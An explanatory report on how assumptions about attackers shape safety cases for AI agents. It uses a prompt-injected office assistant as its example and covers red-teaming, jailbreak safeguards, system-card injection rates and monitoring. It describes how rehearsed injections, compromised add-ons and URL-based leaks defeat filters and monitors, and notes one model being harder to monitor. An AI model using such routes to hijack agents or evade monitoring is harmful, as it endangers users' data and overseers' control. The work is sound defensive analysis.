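The test of the realistic attacker used weaker attacks than the definition allows. The definition gives the attacker no inside knowledge but lets them invent a new message. The test used four published attacks, and the researchers suspect that recent models saw such attacks during training. An attacker who rehearses on a rented copy of the office assistant falls between the table's two columns, and neither column estimates how often that attacker would succeed.

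### Who decides what is realistic

The researchers who design a test usually decide what counts as a realistic attacker, and they disagree. *AttriGuard*'s realistic attacker can't see anything the agent does. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker doesn't know the user's request either, but can watch the agent's visible actions and what its tools return. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* knows the task and can inspect the agent's public tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard attacker as one who knows the whole design and adapts to the defense, but doesn't control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. It adds that disagreements about whether a defense works are often about which attacker to assume.

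A precisely defined attacker can still be unrealistic. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing in common with real attackers.

A defense's designers also decide which cases to count as attacks. *AttriGuard* excludes 62 of the 944 cases in its benchmark. In some, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something misleading. In others, the user had told the agent to follow content that a stranger could edit, such as a to-do list. The paper argues that an agent that follows such a list is doing what the user asked. That is a fair limit on what this defense can promise, but a real attacker could exploit an employee who tells an AI assistant to handle whatever is in the inbox. If all 62 attacks had succeeded, the success rate for stock attacks would have been 6.6 percent instead of zero.

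Practitioners could supply some of the missing evidence, as they did in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. But they can misjudge how exposed their own systems are, and vendors have an interest in assuming attackers their products can stop.

Damianakis and Psounis report attack success as a function of the attacker's budget, so they don't have to choose between two fixed attackers. A company that expects ten tries can look up the success rate for ten, and one that expects a thousand can see whether the test went that far. The company decides which attacker to assume, since it knows what its contracts are worth and would suffer the loss. But the curve covers only the number of tries, so a tester would still have to repeat the experiment with different levels of attacker knowledge and test the add-ons and accounts separately.

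## Attacker assumptions in safety cases

A company that has decided which attackers to worry about still has to show that its agent is safe enough against them. A safety case is a written argument that it is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard. Under that definition, the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", and an agent's environment includes the people who might attack it.

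### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts:

- The *claim* is the conclusion the author wants readers to accept.
- The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains how they support it.
- The *evidence* backs the smaller claims with test results, logs, design documents or expert judgment.
- The *assumptions* are whatever the author takes for granted.

Assumptions about the attacker can enter a safety case through its claims, arguments or evidence. A claim may name the attacker, and an argument may rule out some routes of attack. Evidence often comes from tests in which someone played the attacker, and any limit on what those testers could do becomes an assumption about real attackers, even if nobody writes it down. For example, if the testers had no access to an AI office assistant's mail add-on, the case relies on nobody tampering with it.

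For misuse, the Google DeepMind paper distinguishes an inability case, which rests on the model being incapable of the harm, from a control case, which relies on protective measures because the model is capable of it. The office assistant can send a contract to a stranger, so the company needs a control case.

### A short case for the office assistant

Suppose the company claims that the chance of an outsider getting a contract through the assistant in the coming year is below 1 percent. With invented numbers, its case might run as follows:

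1. Outsiders can reach the assistant only by email. The company has reviewed every add-on and data source.
2. A malicious email succeeds less than 0.05 percent of the time. Testers sent 6,000 known attacks and none worked, which gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/6,000.
3. At most ten malicious emails arrive each year, according to the mail logs.
4. The assistant stays as it was during the tests, because staff need approval to change it.
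5. The yearly chance is therefore below 10 × 0.05 percent, or 0.5 percent.

The arithmetic is right and all the evidence could be genuine. The table shows what happens to each step if the attacker has more skill or knowledge, more time and attempts, or a different starting position.

| Step | Stronger attacker | More patient attacker | Attacker placed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email is the only way in | Holds | Holds | Fails if the attacker supplies an add-on or has an employee's password |
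| 2. Emails succeed less than 0.05% of the time | Fails if the attacker writes a new attack for this filter | Fails if the attacker rehearses and sends only what worked | Irrelevant if the attacker doesn't use email |
| 3. At most ten malicious emails arrive | Fails if the logs missed well-disguised emails | Fails if the attacker keeps sending | Irrelevant if the attacker doesn't use email |
| 4. The assistant stays as tested | Holds | Fails if the attacker waits for an update or slowly corrupts its memory | Fails if the attacker supplies the update |
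| 5. The yearly chance is below 0.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The errors can be large. If each email had an independent 0.05 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who rehearsed might need only one email. If that email worked at least half the time, as the rerun attacks on Claude and GPT models did in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the attacker's chance of success would be at least 100 times the limit in step 5.

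The company could repair the case by specifying the attacker in its claim. It would then claim that the chance is below 1 percent against outsiders who can only send email, use only known attacks and send no more than ten messages a year. That claim is easier to defend, but managers may find that it isn't the assurance they wanted.

### A published case that counts the attacker's time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a much fuller case for an AI assistant whose own users might jailbreak it. The developer is hypothetical and the numbers are illustrative. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three smaller claims support it:

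- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The safeguards, and the developer's rules for responding to new attacks, keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place.

The safety case gives an unusually precise definition of its attacker, a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

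To estimate how much the safeguards slow such a person down, the developer hires a red team, a group paid to get past them. Its members try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each has obtained after a given time. Constant account bans would disrupt this test, so the developer instead tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

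The case then converts this time into risk. If a novice would send *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. The model assumes that

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ give the chance of success after a certain time without and with safeguards. Suppose a novice who sends 10 requests a day would have a 4 percent chance of success after 30 days, or 300 requests. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches that 4 percent only after 90 days.

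The expected yearly harm with safeguards is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₁(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices keep trying. In the example, the safeguards help only to the extent that novices give up before day 90.

This makes the attacker's patience an explicit input, which most tests of defenses lack. The developer measures *E*(*r*) with a red team but gets *f*(*t*) by surveying experts. If the experts underestimate how patient real attackers are, a careful red-team exercise won't correct the error.

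Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team at least as dangerous as the attacker. Its members are more skilled than the average novice, have at least the same resources and information, and earn large sums for succeeding. They keep searching after the product launches and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might.

Those purchases matter because they let a novice use a stronger attacker's work. The researchers simulated a deployment in which somebody releases a universal jailbreak, a simple method for getting the model to answer any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. The developer's rules allow one month to fix the problem or restrict access, so the safety case still holds.

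The safety case wouldn't hold against every kind of attacker. It covers experts only through its first claim, that they gain too little from the assistant to matter, and the operators of GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, were not novices. The third claim depends partly on the judgment that nobody outside the developer is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

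The method also suits slow harms better than prompt injection. Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. A stranger can get a contract if the agent obeys a single instruction, and a response within a month would be too late to recover it. The company could still use the method's measurement by recording how many hours testers need to write an email that the agent obeys.

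### What developers have to state

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which set out five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or review it. Three of the six researchers worked at the institute, so their use of the principles isn't an independent endorsement.

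The first step covers the attacker. The institute recommends but does not require that developers include the threat actors they considered and the assumptions they made. The principles cover users who misuse a model, but not safeguards against theft of the model.

The same step would work for prompt injection. The company could require that the assistant never send a contract to an unapproved address in response to text written by someone who can email it, knows its design and has practiced on a rented copy. A tester would then know which attacker to imitate.

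European rules include a firmer duty to name attackers, but mostly different ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

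ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that developers who follow the code must specify which threat actors, including insiders, their security measures are meant to stop. The code calls this specification a "Security Goal". ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, notes that the goal determines which measures are appropriate.

Many of those measures protect the model's weights. They include background checks on employees, limits on who can enter a data center, and controls on copying the weights. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes an exemption for models less capable than an existing open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the better model for free.

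A developer could therefore write a Security Goal about foreign spies and disloyal employees without mentioning a stranger who emails a customer's agent. That goal would support only one assumption in the office assistant's safety case, that an outsider doesn't have the model's weights.

### Attack rates in system cards

A company often takes the evidence for its safety case from a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's cards include success rates for prompt injection. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the February 2026 card, as reported by VentureBeat, and those for Claude Fable 5 come from the June card, as reported by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

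| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Unspecified | 2.09% |
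| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Unspecified | 0.41% |

Attack success rates against Opus 4.6 range from 0 to 78.6 percent, depending on the task and how many attempts the attacker got. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure. The two 200-attempt results for the graphical interface are the easiest to compare because only the safeguards differ. The safeguards stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

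The coding figures are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher rate, so either the model became easier to hijack or the test became harder. Digital Applied describes the attacks on Fable 5 as adaptive, and a stronger attacker could explain the difference.

Digital Applied doesn't specify whether the 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked or the share of individual attempts that worked. Under the first reading, attacks succeeded in only about one scenario in 244. Under the second, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56 percent of the time, assuming attempts are independent. A company would have to check the card before using the number.

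Rankings also depend on the test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two earlier models. Anthropic has since released newer models. The system card for the latest has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the topics of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

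OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreak resistance doesn't measure how Astra would treat instructions in a stranger's email, so the result isn't comparable to Anthropic's prompt injection rates.

Comparing developers fairly requires giving every model the same test. The Arena came close to doing this for older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A system card would be more useful in a safety case if, for each attack success rate, it reported what the attacker knew, what feedback they received, how many tries they had, whether they could revise a failed attack, which safeguards were running, and what counted as a success.

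### From random web pages to a targeted email

A company might instead base its case on how rarely agents encounter attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 11,700 web pages in a search of 1.2 billion addresses:

11,700 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 10 per million

Models obeyed at most 8 percent of the injections in the researchers' tests, a rate that came from small models reading plain text. An agent that picked pages at random would therefore obey about

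10 × 0.08 = 0.8

injections per million pages. The true figure may be slightly lower, because some of the 11,700 pages came from other search engines. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would obey one injection about every three and a half years. It would probably be harmless, since hardly any of the injections tried to extract secrets.

That is a reasonable estimate for random browsing, provided the web hasn't changed much since the search. It can't support a claim about the office assistant's mail. The general formula is

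obeyed instructions = *N* × *e* × *c*

where *N* is the number of pages or messages the agent reads, *e* is the share that contain an injection, and *c* is the share of injections the agent obeys. For random web pages, *e* is about 0.00001. For messages that an attacker sends to the assistant, *e* is 1, because the attacker put an injection in every one. Even if *c* stayed at 8 percent, the assistant would obey 80,000 per million such messages, about 100,000 times the rate for random pages.

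The attacker can also raise *c* by sending only a message that has already worked in rehearsal.

Targeted messages may be rare enough that the average over all the company's mail is still tiny, but attackers don't choose companies at random. A company with valuable contracts needs to know how likely someone is to target it, which a count of web pages doesn't measure.

### Conditions that void the case

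A safety case will always rest on some assumptions, but a company can write down the conditions that would invalidate it and watch for them.

| Assumption | What would void the case | How the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Email is the only way in | Someone connects a new add-on or data source | Compare live connections with the approved list |
| Emails succeed less than 0.05% of the time | A new attack beats the filter | Keep testing, and pay outsiders who report attacks |
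| At most ten malicious emails arrive a year | An eleventh arrives | Count the emails the filter blocks |
| The assistant stays as tested | The vendor changes the model, or a supplier updates an add-on | Hold back changes until someone has rerun the tests |

The company should also decide in advance what happens when a condition fails. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For the office assistant, a similar rule could switch off outgoing mail after an eleventh malicious email until someone has reviewed the case.

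Monitoring works poorly against the attackers who matter most. If the filter catches 60 percent of malicious emails, ten blocked emails mean about 17 arrived. But if an attacker rehearses an email and it gets through, the number of blocked emails doesn't change, so the condition can fail without triggering an alarm.

The logs may also be misleading. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies also warn that tools can act outside what a company monitors, as postmark-mcp did when it copied its users' mail.

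Monitoring can become harder when a vendor changes models. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools for outside customers, but reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety case that relied on monitoring the older model would need new evidence after the switch.

### Limits that hold if the model is fooled

The company can make its safety case depend less on the attacker's capabilities by assuming that some malicious emails will fool the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends limits on tools and actions that are enforced outside the model, so no text the model reads can override them.

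The brief uses the "lethal trifecta", which is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three, such as the office assistant, can leak data to a stranger. One proposed rule is never to give a single agent all three.

If the company lets the assistant send mail only to approved addresses, and a separate program enforces the list, steps 2 and 3 of the case matter much less. Even a stranger who knows the filter, writes a perfect injection and sends it 1,000 times can't get the program to deliver a contract to an unapproved address. This brings the company closer to an inability case, because the assistant can no longer do what the attacker needs.

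The new case has its own assumptions. It fails if the attacker controls the mailbox of an approved law firm or has an employee's password, if the add-on's supplier copies messages after the program has checked them, or if the assistant can leak data by another route, such as opening a web address that contains the stolen text. The Forum describes systems that block that last route by refusing to open addresses automatically unless they are already publicly indexed. A list of approved recipients also doesn't prevent a misleading summary or a deleted calendar entry.

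Such limits make an agent less useful. An assistant that can write only to approved addresses can't answer a new client until someone adds the client's address. The company could ask an employee to approve each exception. The government agencies recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. A safety case that relies on approval needs evidence of how often busy employees reject bad requests.

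The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This limits the damage from any attacker, including one the company never thought of, so it relies less on an attacker model than any other remedy here. It would also rule out an office assistant that can read contracts. Many companies already use agents for more sensitive tasks than the agencies advise, since most of the systems for which Pan and colleagues had data retrieved confidential information.

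### Revising the case

An attacker model can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for this reason. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps its red team working throughout deployment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest introducing agents in stages, extending their access as evidence accumulates and reducing it after failures.

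Incidents elsewhere should also prompt a company to revise its safety case. When Koi exposed postmark-mcp, any company whose case assumed that a reviewed add-on stays safe had reason to reopen that case, even if the company had never installed the package. The company with the office assistant might respond by pinning the add-on to a reviewed version and blocking connections to unknown servers.

New tests may not show whether the revised safety case is sound. The government agencies warn that results from current evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say this makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The Forum reports that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark. A company that reruns its old tests after an incident might get the same reassuring result because the tests are still based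 on the old assumptions about the attacker.

Public incident reports often omit how the attacker got in, so the company may be unable to tell which assumption failed in an incident at another organization. The safest response is to assume an attacker could use any plausible route, and to restrict the assistant until more details come out.
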